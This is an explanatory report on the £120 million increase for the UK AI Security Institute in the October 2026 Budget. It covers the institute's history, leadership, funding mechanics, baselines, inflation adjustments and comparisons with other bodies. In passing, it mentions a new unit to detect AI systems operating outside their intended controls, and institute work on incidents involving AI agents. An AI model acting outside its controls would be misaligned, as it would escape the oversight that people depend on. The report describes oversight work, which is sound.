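# The £120 million increase for the UK AI Security Institute in the October 2026 Budget

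## The AI Security Institute and how a UK Budget gives it money

In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. HM Treasury's press notice *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave the figure on 24 October, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, presented the Budget to Parliament on 28 October.

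The institute's money is part of a package of AI measures that also includes a new laboratory for biological threats and two cyber defence programmes. HM Treasury wants the £120 million to pay for testing, research and technical standards (agreed methods and thresholds for testing AI systems and reducing their risks).

Healey, the finance minister, had been in the job for three months. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, dismissed the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and gave Healey her job. The minister for AI is Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham promoted from a junior post. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said the Prime Minister had given him "a seat at the cabinet table". He attends Cabinet but is not a full cabinet minister (Ball, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026).

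### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team named after the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit on AI safety hosted by Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, at Bletchley Park. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes itself on its website as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

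The institute's founding task was to advance knowledge of AI safety by "carefully examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI", according to the 2023 announcement quoted in SC Media UK's *More Than a Name*. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The institute concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It examines some of them before their developers release them, which is called pre-deployment testing.

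It also publishes research, including a recent study comparing the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A minister can use this gap to estimate how long a company's controls on a dangerous ability will matter before the same ability is free to download.

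In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. (The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a register of national AI policies, dates the change to January.) According to *UK AI Security Institute established*, an account of the announcement by the trade body ADS Group, the institute would concentrate on AI's most serious risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. The government also created a team inside the institute to study criminal misuse of AI.

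The institute kept its central task when it changed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, so the two can be treated as the same organisation when comparing budgets across years. The purposes that the Treasury gave for the £120 million in 2026, testing new systems and understanding their capabilities, are close to those of 2023. Some subjects did drop out, and the institute gained a team for criminal misuse. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a government turning from reliable and ethical AI towards fighting crime and security threats, while the OECD entry describes a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. The institute's security work also extends beyond crime and hacking. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes work by the institute and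 the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human supervision.

### Who runs it

The institute had new leadership when the October 2026 Budget increased its funding. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the founding director, Oliver Ilott, had been promoted to a post in the institute's parent department, and that Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had taken over as interim director. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) named his successor as Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser on AI who had helped set up the institute.

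Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the original taskforce and most recently led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams as a deputy director, so UKTN was wrong to present him as a newcomer. He and de Zoete now lead the institute together. The institute posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website on 30 November, introducing it as a letter from "AISI's Directors".

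A third change followed at the end of September, when Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute's research programme, gave up her full-time role as chief technology officer for personal reasons. She became Vice-Chair and continues to give strategic advice, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell had held their posts for about two months when Healey delivered the Budget.

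### Part of government, without a regulator's powers

AISI is part of central government, not an independent agency or a company. It has no income from fees or fines, so it depends on the money ministers allot to it. Until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Burnham abolished DSIT in his first days in office (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026) and distributed its work among other ministries.

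The government described the institute's new home in two ways. On 22 July the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) stated that responsibility for it would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. On 24 July the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new organisation that combines the Prime Minister's staff with core Cabinet Office functions. The descriptions overlap, and both put the institute at the centre of government, but neither makes clear whose accounts will show its spending. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, so a reader might look for its funding in the budget of a department that no longer exists.

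The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce, led by Narayan and chaired by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. It is separate from the 2023 taskforce, and its job is to carry out the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI in public services. Ball found it unclear how much of the scattered AI portfolio Narayan would oversee day to day, and quoted a consultant who expected to get no work done with government before September or October while officials moved between posts. The Budget gave the institute more money just as it was settling into a new department.

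AISI tests AI models with their developers' agreement and is not a regulator. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against internet companies, but AISI has no comparable Act to enforce. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or forbid a release. It maintains its access to models through cooperation, such as a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models and said this followed work with leading developers and the US government.

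Narayan's language reflects these limits. His speech of 12 October began with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created with four inspectors because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Those inspectors had a right to enter mills, whereas Narayan's message to AI companies that cannot adequately control a system's risks, "do not release the system", was only an appeal. Just before the Treasury's announcement, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether an institute on these terms was still fit for purpose. A larger budget does not settle that question, which is about legal powers.

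### How the government pays for such a body

In a British Budget speech, the Chancellor announces funding but does not transfer it. Several more decisions, each with its own documents, must follow before the money reaches a scientist's salary.

The Treasury first sets each department's budget for several years ahead in a Spending Review. Financial years run from 1 April to 31 March, so "2026-27" starts in April 2026. The review of June 2025 fixed day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and investment budgets up to 2029-30. Highways Magazine reported that it set aside £2 billion for AI from 2026-27 to 2029-30, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put the institute's part of that sum at £240 million. The Treasury agrees a total with the institute's parent department, which divides it, so the institute has no settlement of its own.

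In a Budget the Chancellor can change those plans. Healey (2026) spoke for the government as a whole in his *Budget 2026 speech*, while the detail of a Budget belongs in the accompanying Treasury document, *Budget 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026). That document has separate chapters for policy decisions and government spending. By convention, the first lists measures and their costs, and the second gives departments' totals. A reader has to check both because the Chancellor can pay for a new measure in different ways. He can raise a department's total, draw on a reserve that the Treasury has already counted, or leave the department to find the money by spending less on something else. The institute may receive the full amount in every case, but only a higher departmental total leaves the rest of the department's work untouched.

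Parliament then has to authorise the spending. Departments ask for that authority in documents called Estimates, which contain legal limits rather than forecasts. Each department presents a Main Estimate near the start of the financial year and can present a Supplementary Estimate towards its end. If some of the £120 million is for 2026-27, it would usually appear in the Supplementary Estimate of early 2027. Money for later years would appear in later Main Estimates. Members of Parliament vote on limits for a whole department, so they don't vote on the institute's funding separately.

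After the year ends, the department publishes accounts, which the National Audit Office examines. The amount the department actually spent is called the outturn. The Treasury's *Budget 2025 Data Sources* separates outturn data, which then ran to 2024-25, from forecasts for later years, and notes that the costings of policy decisions are estimates. The £120 million is a planned figure until the accounts for the relevant years are published.

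The Treasury also divides all departmental spending into resource spending, which covers day-to-day costs such as pay, rent and travel, and capital spending, which buys lasting assets such as buildings and computers. It counts most research and development as capital because it considers knowledge a lasting asset too. The salary of a scientist on a research project can therefore count as capital, while a press officer's salary is resource. A department may not move capital money into its day-to-day budget without the Treasury's consent.

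Working out how much an announcement adds also requires a baseline, which is what the body would have received without the new decision. Suppose a fictional government body, the Harbour Laboratory, spends £50 million this year, and a Spending Review has already set a gently declining budget for the next three years. The Chancellor then announces "an additional £30 million" for research, spread evenly over those years.

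| £ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, resource | 30 | 27 | 24 | 81 |
| Baseline, capital | 20 | 18 | 16 | 54 |
| Addition, capital | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| New budget | 60 | 55 | 50 | 165 |

The laboratory gains 22 per cent over the baseline of £135 million. Compared with the £50 million it spends today, it gains £10 million in Year 1 and nothing in Year 3. Both comparisons are correct, so a minister could cite the first and a critic the second.

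The timing of the increase also matters. If the Chancellor had put the whole £30 million into Year 1, the laboratory would have £80 million, then £45 million, then £40 million. It could buy computers with the extra money in Year 1, but it would struggle to hire permanent staff because it could not afford them a year later. Because the addition is capital, the laboratory also could not simply use it to cover the shortfall in its shrinking resource budget, which pays for administration.

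If recruitment goes slowly and the accounts for Year 1 show an outturn of £52 million, the laboratory will have spent £8 million less than its new budget and only £2 million more than its baseline. The department would need the Treasury's agreement to carry any of the unspent £8 million into Year 2.

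## Establishing what was allocated, for which years and from which budget

The Treasury announced on 24 October 2026 that the AI Security Institute would receive an extra £120 million. In the announcement, it did not say when the funding would start or end, how it would be split between resource and capital spending, where it would come from or which department would hold it. Anyone judging the decision needs these details, because £120 million in a single year is very different from £30 million a year for four years.

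### The announcement of 24 October

The notice lists the institute's allocation as one of four items under the heading "AI Security". HM Treasury promised "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute" and added a clause about testing, research and technical standards. The notice also quotes Healey, Narayan and the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, but none of them mentioned the institute. Narayan talked about a new AI Biosecurity Lab.

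HM Treasury described the £120 million as "additional", a word it also used for the Sovereign AI Fund, which already existed and invests public money in British AI companies. It used "new" for programmes it was starting, such as the biosecurity initiative. The £120 million therefore comes on top of an existing budget. HM Treasury did not state the size of that budget, so the wording does not show how large the institute's total budget will be.

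In public accounting, "investment" usually means capital spending, but in the same notice HM Treasury used it for the whole AI package, which includes research on jobs as well as laboratories. The word alone is therefore not enough to show that the £120 million is capital.

News reports of the same £120 million disagree slightly about the date it was announced. GOV.UK published the notice at 6 a.m. on 24 October. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) appeared in the newspaper City AM at one minute past midnight, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates the government's statement to 23 October. The Treasury had probably given journalists the text in advance.

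### The speech and the Budget document of 28 October

Healey delivered the Budget four days later. Koopman reported that day that Healey had argued the need for state action is plainer in AI than in any other field, and that the figure for the institute was still £120 million. Koopman also noted that ministers had publicised much of the package beforehand. The Budget-day figure repeats the earlier promise and does not add a second £120 million.

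The Budget document is more authoritative than a press notice because the Treasury lays it before Parliament. In HM Treasury's printed edition, chapter 6, "Policy Decisions", begins on page 99 and an annex on government spending begins on page 145. The web edition has different chapter numbers, and its chapter 6 is "Hope for the future", so a reader following a reference needs to know which edition it comes from.

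The table of policy decisions in a Budget normally has a row for each measure and a column for each financial year. A minus sign marks a cost to the government. If the institute has its own row, entries of −40 in 2027-28, 2028-29 and 2029-30, for example, would mean that the money lasts three years and that the Treasury has added it to its earlier spending plans.

The Treasury sometimes groups small measures, so the institute could also share a row with other AI programmes. A shared row would confirm an addition to the government's plans but would not show how much the institute receives each year. If no row covers the institute, its money most likely comes from a reserve or an existing departmental budget, so a missing row would not be evidence that the government had dropped the promise.

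HM Treasury wrote in the document's opening summary that "all policy at this Budget is fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031-32. This means the Treasury believes that its tax and borrowing plans cover everything in the Budget. The statement does not identify the source of any single allocation, and it would still be true if a cut to another programme paid for the institute's increase.

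### How many years the sum covers

The Treasury did give periods for other parts of the package, such as £10 million "per year" for work on how AI will change jobs. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute, but only a single sum for the AI Security Institute.

It is therefore a mistake to treat £120 million as an annual budget, or even as an annual increase. The yearly amount depends on the period:

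| If the money covers | Average increase per year |
|---|---|
| 2027-28 only | £120 million |
| 2027-28 and 2028-29 | £60 million |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £40 million |
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £30 million |

The government's existing plans make some of these periods more likely than others. Departments have day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and investment budgets up to 2029-30. Healey told MPs that the next Spending Review would take place in 2027. That review will set budgets for later years, so he had little reason to commit money for those years now. Most of the money probably falls after April 2027, because only five months of 2026-27 remained on Budget day, leaving little time to recruit specialists or buy computers.

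The £120 million most plausibly covers two or three years, which would give the institute an extra £40 million to £60 million a year. This is an inference from how the government plans its spending, and yearly figures in the Budget document's table would override it. The amounts could also be uneven, starting small and growing as the institute hires more people.

### Resource or capital, new money or old

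The announcement does not divide the £120 million between resource and capital. The stated purposes are mostly research, which suggests capital funding, but some of the institute's work, such as advising ministers, would normally need resource funding. The increase is probably a mixture of the two, with more capital than resource.

Whether the money is for day-to-day (resource) or investment (capital) spending affects how long it could last as well as how it can be used. Under the current plans, resource money could last until March 2029 at the latest, and capital money until March 2030, when those budgets end.

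The government's fiscal rules give Healey little reason to favour either resource (day-to-day) or capital funding. One rule requires tax receipts to cover day-to-day spending, and he had £15 billion to spare against it in 2029-30. Even if the whole £120 million were resource spending in that year, it would use only 0.8 per cent of the margin.

The £120 million is new money for the institute, but not necessarily for other government budgets. It adds to the £240 million that the 2025 Spending Review had already set aside, as Civil Service World reported at the time. A report that the government is "funding the institute with £120 million" leaves out that earlier allocation.

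The £120 million is new money for the government as a whole only if the Treasury raised its total spending plans to provide it. A transfer of this size between programmes would be easy to overlook. DSIT, the institute's parent department at the time, put its capital budget at £14,486.3 million in its Supplementary Estimates memorandum for 2025-26, and £120 million is less than 1 per cent of that. If ministers took the money from the science programmes that DSIT used to run, the institute would receive the full amount without any increase in total funding for British research.

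The institute's parent department, DSIT, may also receive slightly less than £120 million. Under the Barnett formula, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland receive a share when the UK government spends more on certain services in England, and the Treasury can deduct that share from an announced total. In 2025-26 the government announced £42 million for its AI Exemplars programme, and DSIT's budget rose by £40.5 million after this deduction. The same proportional deduction would reduce £120 million to about £116 million. The Treasury may make no deduction for the institute, since testing AI models serves the whole of the UK.

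### Which department holds the money

Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that the Prime Minister was merging DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade and returning digital policy to the culture department. The next day, the Cabinet Office announced that it would take over the institute. Someone who read only the first report would look for the institute's money in the merged ministry, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, rather than the Cabinet Office.

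Other parts of the reorganisation took longer. On 8 September three ministers, from the Cabinet Office and the business and culture departments, wrote jointly to Parliament's Science and Technology Committee about the changes. Three days later Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers had admitted parts of the former DSIT still had no department to move to.

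The minister Narayan's name on the Treasury's announcement does not show whether the Cabinet Office or the new business department holds the institute's budget. He appears to work across both, since GOV.UK lists both as publishers of the speech he gave on 12 October.

The evidence suggests that the increase comes from the Cabinet Office's budget, although the accounts may use the name of the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The institute's website still named DSIT on 1 December, but that is out of date.

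The move complicates comparisons of departmental budgets, because when the government transfers work between departments, the existing money normally goes with it. If, for example, the institute already had £60 million for a given year and the Budget added £40 million, the Cabinet Office's budget would rise by £100 million, but £60 million of that would have come from DSIT's budget and only £40 million would be an increase for the institute.

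The Cabinet Office's tables may not list the institute separately either. In the 2025-26 memorandum, DSIT divided its capital budget among thirteen headings. The Information Commissioner's Office had its own line, for £2.9 million, but the institute had none, probably because it was a directorate inside the department and not a separate body. If the Cabinet Office follows the same practice, it will include the £120 million under a broader heading.

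### The £120 million within the AI package

Press reports put the whole AI package at about £600 million, £621 million or more than £700 million. On 24 October the government described it only as "hundreds of millions". EconoTimes reached £621 million by adding up the items in the announcement, and noted that ministers had not presented this as an official total. The table below lists the same items, followed by two that Koopman reported on Budget day.

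| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| *Security items on 24 October* | *415* |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 |
| Research and procurement scheme run by Sovereign AI | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute, over three years | 23 |
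| Chip-design academy | 18 |
| AI challenge prize | 15 |
| *All listed items on 24 October* | *621* |
| National Agentic Security Unit, added on 28 October | 40 |
| Cyber security in public services, added on 28 October | 24 |
| *All listed items by 28 October* | *685* |

Reuters and Sky News rounded the first announcement to about £600 million, according to EconoTimes. Koopman wrote "more than £600m", as did Stan (2026) in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. The £130 million in Stan's title is the combined funding for the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield, and excludes the institute.

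Koopman's later figure of more than £700 million is higher than the £685 million in the table. The £10 million a year for research on jobs, which EconoTimes left out of its sum, may explain the difference, since two years of it would bring the total to £705 million. But this money may overlap with the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, as both seem to pay for research on AI's economic effects, so adding the two could count some money twice.

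The National Agentic Security Unit, at £40 million, is the largest of the Budget-day additions. Its job is to detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and to respond to incidents. Koopman listed the unit and the institute separately, each with its own sum, although the institute also studies AI agents and how to respond when they cause incidents.

The AI Biosecurity Lab's £100 million is also easily confused with the institute's £120 million, because the sums are close and both appear under AI security. The lab's money is part of the £165 million biosecurity initiative, which also includes £65 million for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures. Hürriyet Daily News reported the institute's increase first, then the lab as a further investment.

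OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the lab up to £200 million between them. According to EconoTimes, this support consists of computing resources, access to models and technical help, not cash. It is neither public spending nor money for the institute. The reported total of over £600 million excludes the companies' support and includes £206 million for British AI firms, research and skills. It is therefore a coincidence that adding the companies' support to the £415 million of security items gives a similar figure, £615 million.

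Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) makes a different error in its headline, which calls the entire package security funding. Only about two-thirds of the £621 million, or some $560 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used, was for security programmes. The institute's £120 million was 29 per cent of the security money announced on 24 October and 19 per cent of the total for all the listed items. With the two Budget-day additions, its share of the security money falls to 25 per cent.

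## Comparing the increase with the institute's earlier budgets

Before the October 2026 Budget, the government planned to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until March 2030. If ministers spread the extra £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned. The percentage increase depends on how many years the extra money covers and which earlier figure is used for comparison. Several of the earlier figures cover more than one year and are easy to mistake for annual budgets.

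### The funding record since 2023

The government first committed money in April 2023, when it announced an initial £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. This was start-up funding, not an annual budget. If it had to cover 2023-24 and 2024-25, it averaged £50 million a year, though the taskforce probably spent less in the first year because it was still recruiting for much of 2023.

When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, the government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024-25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

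DSIT (2025) put the institute's research and development budget for 2025-26 at £66 million, to the nearest million, in a table published on 30 October 2025. Writers often cite this as the institute's yearly budget, but it applies only to 2025-26 and excludes any costs that the Treasury does not count as research.

The largest sum before 2026 was the £240 million that the UK government set aside in the June 2025 Spending Review for the institute "to remain at the forefront of frontier AI research". Four months later, DSIT divided the sum into £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30. It explained in a footnote that the money was for planned activity "to maintain current operations", although the government's earlier wording had seemed to suggest growth.

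The new yearly budget was £6 million, or 9 per cent, lower than the £66 million for 2025-26. Over four years, the institute would receive £24 million less than if its budget had stayed the same. One-fifth of the £120 million announced in 2026 would reverse this cut.

Only two of the nine budget lines in DSIT's table were lower in 2029-30 than in 2025-26: the institute's and the UK's contribution to European Union programmes. DSIT attributed the fall in the EU line partly to the end of a temporary guarantee scheme, but it did not explain why the institute could maintain its operations with less money. The institute's 2025-26 budget may have included one-off costs, or the institute may have had to contribute to the savings of at least 5 per cent that DSIT had promised in the Spending Review.

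| Announced | Amount | Years covered | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up period | Promise |
| June 2025 | £240 million | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Spending Review allocation |
| October 2025 | £66 million | 2025-26 | Planned budget |
| October 2025 | £60 million a year | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | Planned budget, dividing up the £240 million |
| October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | Promise of additional money |

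None of these figures shows what the institute actually spent. In the performance overview of its accounts for 2025-26, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and grown to over 100 technical staff, but not what it had spent. The planned budget is an imperfect substitute, because DSIT warned that actual spending might not match its plans and that it might move money between years or away from programmes that underspent.

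If the institute spent only £55 million of its £66 million budget in 2025-26, for example, a budget of £100 million would be 82 per cent higher than its spending that year and 52 per cent higher than its budget.

### Turning the £120 million into a yearly increase

The £120 million is half of £240 million, but it amounts to a 50 per cent increase in the institute's funding only if both sums cover the same four years. The first of those years, 2026-27, was already more than half over on Budget day.

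For any other period, the increase should be compared with the baseline for the same years. The baseline is £60 million a year, so the increase doubles the two-year baseline of £120 million and adds two-thirds to the three-year baseline of £180 million. The table below assumes the institute receives the same amount of new money each year.

| Years covered | Baseline for those years | Yearly increase | New yearly budget | Rise over baseline | Rise over the £66 million of 2025-26 |
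|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (2027-28 and 2028-29) | £120 million | £60 million | £120 million | 100% | 82% |
| Three (2027-28 to 2029-30) | £180 million | £40 million | £100 million | 67% | 52% |
| Four (2026-27 to 2029-30) | £240 million | £30 million | £90 million | 50% | 36% |

The last two columns show the rise over the baseline and the rise over £66 million. The first is the effect of Healey's decision. The second is closer to what the institute's staff will notice, because it compares the new budget with a recent one. The second percentage is lower throughout the table because part of the new money makes up for the planned cut.

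The new money most likely covers three years if it is capital, as nearly all of DSIT's funding was. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, put the department's settlement at £63 billion of capital and £2 billion of day-to-day funding.

The institute's planned £60 million for 2029-30 must be capital too, because the government had not set any day-to-day budgets for that year. If the new money is also capital, it could run from April 2027 to March 2030.

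If much of the increase is for day-to-day costs, it is more likely to cover two years. The institute would then have £120 million a year, and its planned budget would fall back to £60 million in 2029-30 unless the 2027 Spending Review provided more.

If the increase instead grew from £20 million in 2027-28 to £40 million in 2028-29 and £60 million in 2029-30, the institute's budget would be £80 million, then £100 million, then £120 million. The total would still be two-thirds above the baseline, but the budget would rise by only a third in the first year and reach twice what DSIT had planned in the last.

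All these calculations assume that the baseline was still £60 million a year when Healey made his decision. DSIT published that plan a year earlier, and the institute has since moved to another department. If ministers had changed its budget before October 2026, the percentages would be different.

### Adjusting for inflation

The figures so far are in cash terms. Prices will rise, so £100 million in 2029-30 will buy less than it did in 2025-26.

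In the Spending Review, the UK government planned for DSIT's capital budget to rise from £14.7 billion in 2025-26 to £16.2 billion in 2029-30, which is about 2.5 per cent a year in cash. It described the same increase as 0.5 per cent a year after inflation. The difference implies that the Treasury expected inflation of about 2 per cent a year.

Dividing a future budget by 1.02 for each year after 2025-26 converts it to 2025-26 prices. A budget of £100 million in 2027-28, two years later, is therefore worth £100 million ÷ 1.02², or £96.1 million. The table applies this calculation to an increase of £40 million a year for three years.

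| Year | Baseline in 2025-26 prices | New budget in cash | New budget in 2025-26 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027-28 | £57.7 million | £100 million | £96.1 million |
| 2028-29 | £56.5 million | £100 million | £94.2 million |
| 2029-30 | £55.4 million | £100 million | £92.4 million |

After inflation, the new budget averages about £94 million a year, 43 per cent more than the £66 million of 2025-26. In cash, the rise was 52 per cent. The £120 million is worth about £113 million in 2025-26 prices. Without the increase, the institute's budget in 2029-30 would have been 9 per cent lower than in 2025-26 in cash and 16 per cent lower in real terms.

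The rise over the baseline is still 67 per cent after adjusting for inflation, because higher prices reduce the value of the baseline and the new budget by the same proportion.

The 2 per cent estimate may be too low. It dates from June 2025, and HM Treasury wrote in the 2026 Budget document that conflict in the Middle East and the war in Ukraine had pushed up costs for families and businesses. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the institute's new budget would average about £92 million in 2025-26 prices, 39 per cent above the 2025-26 level. Both rates are for general inflation, and the prices of the specialist labour and computing that the institute buys may move differently.

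### How the comparison goes wrong

The most common mistake is to compare the £120 million, a total for several years, with the institute's one-year budget of £66 million. Adding the two gives £186 million, which could lead someone to report that the budget has almost tripled. That would be roughly true only if the institute received the whole increase in a single year.

The same mistake would have been even more misleading in 2025. The £240 million in the Spending Review was more than three and a half times the institute's £66 million budget for 2025-26, but its yearly budget was about to fall.

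Another mistake is to count the same money twice. The government announced the £240 million in June 2025 and again that autumn in *55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, a press notice about research budgets for the same four years. Adding both announcements to the 2026 increase gives £600 million, but the correct total is £360 million. The £240 million is also part of two larger sums, the £2 billion for AI in the Spending Review and DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget, so adding it to either would also count it twice.

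The institute's change of department can also make existing funding look like an increase. Its GOV.UK page now places it in the Cabinet Office, whose capital budget the government had planned to reduce to £0.2 billion by 2029-30. Adding an institute with £100 million of capital funding would raise that budget by about half, but most of the rise would be money transferred from DSIT.

Comparisons can also leave out resources that the institute uses but does not pay for. The government's AI Research Resource is a network of supercomputers for researchers, and ministers promised the institute priority access to it in 2023. The network includes Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol launched in July 2025. The Spending Review provided for a twentyfold expansion of the network and, separately, up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. The institute's budget does not include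 the cost of these machines.

This free computing adds to the institute's total resources, so the new money increases those resources by a smaller proportion than it increases the budget. If the institute uses computing worth £20 million a year on public machines, an extra £40 million a year would raise its total resources from £80 million to £120 million, an increase of 50 per cent, while its budget alone would rise by 67 per cent. The £20 million is only an illustration, but any constant amount of computing would have the same effect.

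Outside partners also contribute to some of the institute's projects. Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* describes a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The institute leads the project with partners including Anthropic, Amazon and Canada's AI Safety Institute. Some of the £15 million may already be in the institute's budget and some may come from the partners, so a comparison of budgets should not add the whole sum or assume that the institute is paying all of it.

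### Comparisons with other British bodies

DSIT's table of research budgets has the best comparable British figures because it covers the same years and uses the same accounting rules for each body. The National Measurement System pays for laboratories that maintain the country's measurement standards. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research that may well fail. The table below compares their planned budgets with the institute's, before and after an increase of £40 million a year for three years.

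| Body | 2025-26 | 2029-30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, earlier plan | £66 million | £60 million | −9% |
| AI Security Institute, with the increase | £66 million | £100 million | +52% |
| National Measurement System | £130 million | £145 million | +12% |
| ARIA | £184 million | £400 million | +117% |

With the new money, the institute's budget would grow much faster than the National Measurement System's but would still be smaller. ARIA's budget would be four times as large as the institute's and would have grown more than twice as fast. DSIT also said it would look for opportunities to raise ARIA's budget further, but did not say the same about the institute's.

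These figures help in judging the government's priorities. In 2025 it planned to expand ARIA rapidly and keep the institute slightly below its existing size, but in 2026 it changed its plan for the institute. The figures do not show how much money the institute needs, because the three bodies spend money differently. Measurement laboratories have expensive equipment to maintain, and ARIA gives most of its money to researchers elsewhere, while the institute employs many of its own researchers. The figures for the other two bodies also date from October 2025, and later decisions may have changed them.

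The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is an older comparison. In March 2024, the Chancellor gave it £50 million over five years, or £10 million a year, according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. He said this doubled the government's total investment to £100 million.

The AI Security Institute's increase would be four times as large per year as the Turing Institute's award if it lasts three years. The total amounts, £120 million and £50 million, differ by a factor of only 2.4. However, the two bodies do different work, and the Turing Institute also raises money from other sources, so the comparison shows the relative size of the awards, not which institute is better funded overall.

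### Comparisons with other countries

The UK has spent far more on its institute than the United States or Canada spent on theirs at the start. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute that same year, or C$10 million a year, then worth between £5 million and £6 million.

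Hürriyet Daily News converted the £120 million into $161 million. That sum covers several years, so it isn't directly comparable with the $10 million the US Congress provided for 2024 alone. At the same exchange rate, a yearly budget of £100 million is about $134 million, roughly thirteen times the American figure.

The gap is large enough that Britain probably still spends more, but the American and Canadian figures are founding budgets from 2024, so they cannot be used to establish the ratio in 2026. The American centre's budget also doesn't cover everyone who works on the subject, because the centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a large federal agency with its own AI researchers and laboratories.

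The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act. Its staff assess models, but they also write guidance and supervise companies. Even an exact budget figure would include regulatory work that the British institute has no power to do, so a larger budget would not necessarily mean more testing.

### A comparison with AI companies

The institute examines products made by companies with far more money than it has. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the AI Biosecurity Lab credits for using their models, worth up to £200 million according to HM Treasury. That maximum is two-thirds more than the government's £120 million increase for the institute.

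However, credits may cost a company much less to provide than their stated value, which is normally based on the price it charges customers. The £200 million is also a maximum, and HM Treasury did not say what period it covers. The laboratory can use credits only to run the companies' models, whereas the institute can use its budget to hire staff or buy computing from any supplier.

The comparison is also a poor guide to how much either company spends on developing its models or making them safe. Even accurate figures for that spending would not be a useful target for the institute's budget, because a company pays to train models and serve millions of customers, while the institute tests models that already exist. A smaller budget can be enough for that testing if developers provide good access. The institute's costs depend more on how many models it tests and how difficult the tests are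 than on the companies' total spending.

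## What the money is meant to pay for, and what that costs

HM Treasury said the £120 million is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. The institute was already doing all three, so the increase will pay for more of this work or harder versions of it. The three differ widely in cost. Testing needs specialists, purpose-built simulations and computing. The institute can spend almost any sum on research, because it can pass money on to universities. Standards mostly take the time of a few experienced people.

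### One evaluation from start to finish

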